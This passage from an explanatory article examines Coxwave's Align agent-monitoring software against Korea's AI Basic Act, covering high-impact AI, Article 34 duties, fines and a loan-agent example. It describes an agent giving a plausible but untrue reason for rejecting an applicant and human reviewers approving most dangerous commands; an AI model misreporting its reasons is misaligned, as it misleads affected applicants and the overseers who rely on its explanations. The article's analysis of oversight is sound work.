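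Align, as Coxwave sells it today, would not have detected any of these incidents, because the agents were working on engineers' own tools and systems. According to Venture Square, Coxwave also wants to lead what it calls the AgentOps market (tools for operating agents) in finance, healthcare, law and manufacturing. Mistakes in these industries may not trigger error messages. For example, an agent could leave a drug allergy out of a patient summary without causing a software failure that would alert an engineer.

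The Anthropic and Amazon examples are also biased in favour of monitoring companies, since they include only cases that somebody noticed. Venture Square quotes Joowon Kim as promising to detect potential errors even while a system is operating normally. Testing that promise would require errors that no company has yet disclosed.

### What Korea's AI Basic Act requires

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to AI business operators, a group that includes companies that develop AI and companies that use someone else's AI in their own products or services. Its strictest everyday rules concern "high-impact" AI, which means a system that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and that works in one of the areas listed in the law:

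- energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities
- healthcare and medical devices
- transport
- the use of biometric data in criminal investigations
- decisions with major effects on a person's rights, such as hiring and loan screening
- decisions by public bodies, such as who qualifies for a service
- the evaluation of pupils in schools and kindergartens

The government can add areas to the list by decree. A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry if unsure. The online shop's refund agent is not on the list. Of Coxwave's four target industries, the list includes healthcare and part of finance (loan screening), but not law or manufacturing.

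Even within these areas, few systems may count as high-impact at first. When the law took effect, the ministry indicated that vehicles able to operate without a driver were about the only products in use that clearly qualified, largely because people still made the final decision with other products. A bank whose staff approve every loan after reading an AI's recommendation may therefore avoid the high-impact rules, but that could change if the bank lets an agent approve small loans alone. The law created little work for monitoring companies when it took effect, but it could create more as agents become more independent.

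Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to have a risk management plan and a user protection plan. As far as is technically possible, they must be able to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the data used to train it. People must manage and supervise the system. Operators must also document what they did to make the system safe and trustworthy, and the decree requires them to keep those documents for five years.

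A separate rule applies to far more companies. Anyone who offers a product or service that uses generative or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance and label what generative AI produces. The shop's assistant has to follow this rule even though a mistaken refund is not a high-impact matter. Developers of the largest models, those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, must also assess risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. Coxwave plans to use small models, which fall far below that threshold.

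### The penalties

The largest fine under the Act is KRW 30 million, or about $20,500. It applies to operators that fail to tell users about the AI, foreign companies that must appoint a representative in Korea and don't, and companies that ignore an order to stop or correct a violation. The ministry can therefore investigate a company with no risk management plan for its high-impact AI and order it to write one, but can fine it under the Act only if it refuses.

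The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there should be none before late January 2027. During this period it planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents.

The maximum fine of KRW 30 million is less than the AWS price of one Align unit for three years. Fines alone give companies little reason to buy monitoring software, particularly since the easiest way to avoid the most common fine is to add a sentence to the chat window. But an order to stop using a system could cost a bank far more than the fine. A company that neglected its duties under the Act will also be in a worse position in court if someone sues after a wrong decision, and large clients may start asking their suppliers for proof of compliance. By late 2026, these pressures had not produced a visible rush to buy monitoring software.

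### Which duties monitoring software can help with

Suppose a bank lets an agent decide on small loans, and the agent rejects a nurse's application because it reads her monthly salary as her annual one. The table shows how software like the planned version of Align could help.

| Duty | How monitoring could help | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Count how often the agent misreads documents, and warn when the rate rises | Decide which risks to accept, and fix the agent |
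| Explanation | Show which records the agent consulted before its decision | Explain the criteria and describe the training data |
| User protection | Find other applicants with the same error | Reopen their cases and compensate them |
| Human supervision | Send suspicious decisions to an employee | Give the employee enough time and the authority to overrule the agent |
| Records | Store traces, alerts and what staff did about them | Write the plans and policies, and keep everything for five years |

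Record-keeping is the best match. A trace shows the salary the agent read and the figure it passed to the scoring system, so the bank can prove what happened to the nurse's application. But traces alone do not show that the bank took safety measures. For that, it needs documents about its rules, tests and who was responsible, and producing those is closer to consulting work.

Explaining a decision is harder than the table suggests. The trace shows what the agent did, and the agent may also write down a reason, but that reason isn't always the true one. A language model that rejected the nurse because of the misread salary might cite her short employment history instead if that sounds more plausible. The software can check the stated reason against the records, which would catch a false statement about her employment, but not a true one that played no part in the decision. The bank also has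 to get information about training data from the model's developer, since monitoring won't reveal it.

The supervision duty is the easiest one for software to appear to satisfy. An "approve" button puts a person in the process, but Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and got worse as the requests went on. A bank that sends an employee 300 loan decisions a day gets very little supervision, even though a person approves each one. Monitoring software can help by sending the employee fewer and more doubtful cases, and by recording how often the employee disagrees with the agent. A month without disagreements means either that the agent made no mistakes or that the employee isn't reading the cases.

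A bank that buys the software also takes on new obligations. Loan conversations contain salaries, debts and identity numbers, and Korea's personal information law still applies when the bank passes them to a supplier. The bank would need a contract that limits what Coxwave may do with the data, and might want the software to remove names before the data leaves the bank's servers. If Align could block decisions as well as record them, the bank would have to include Align's mistakes in its risk plan, because a faulty guardrail could wrongly stop an applicant's loan, just as the agent could.
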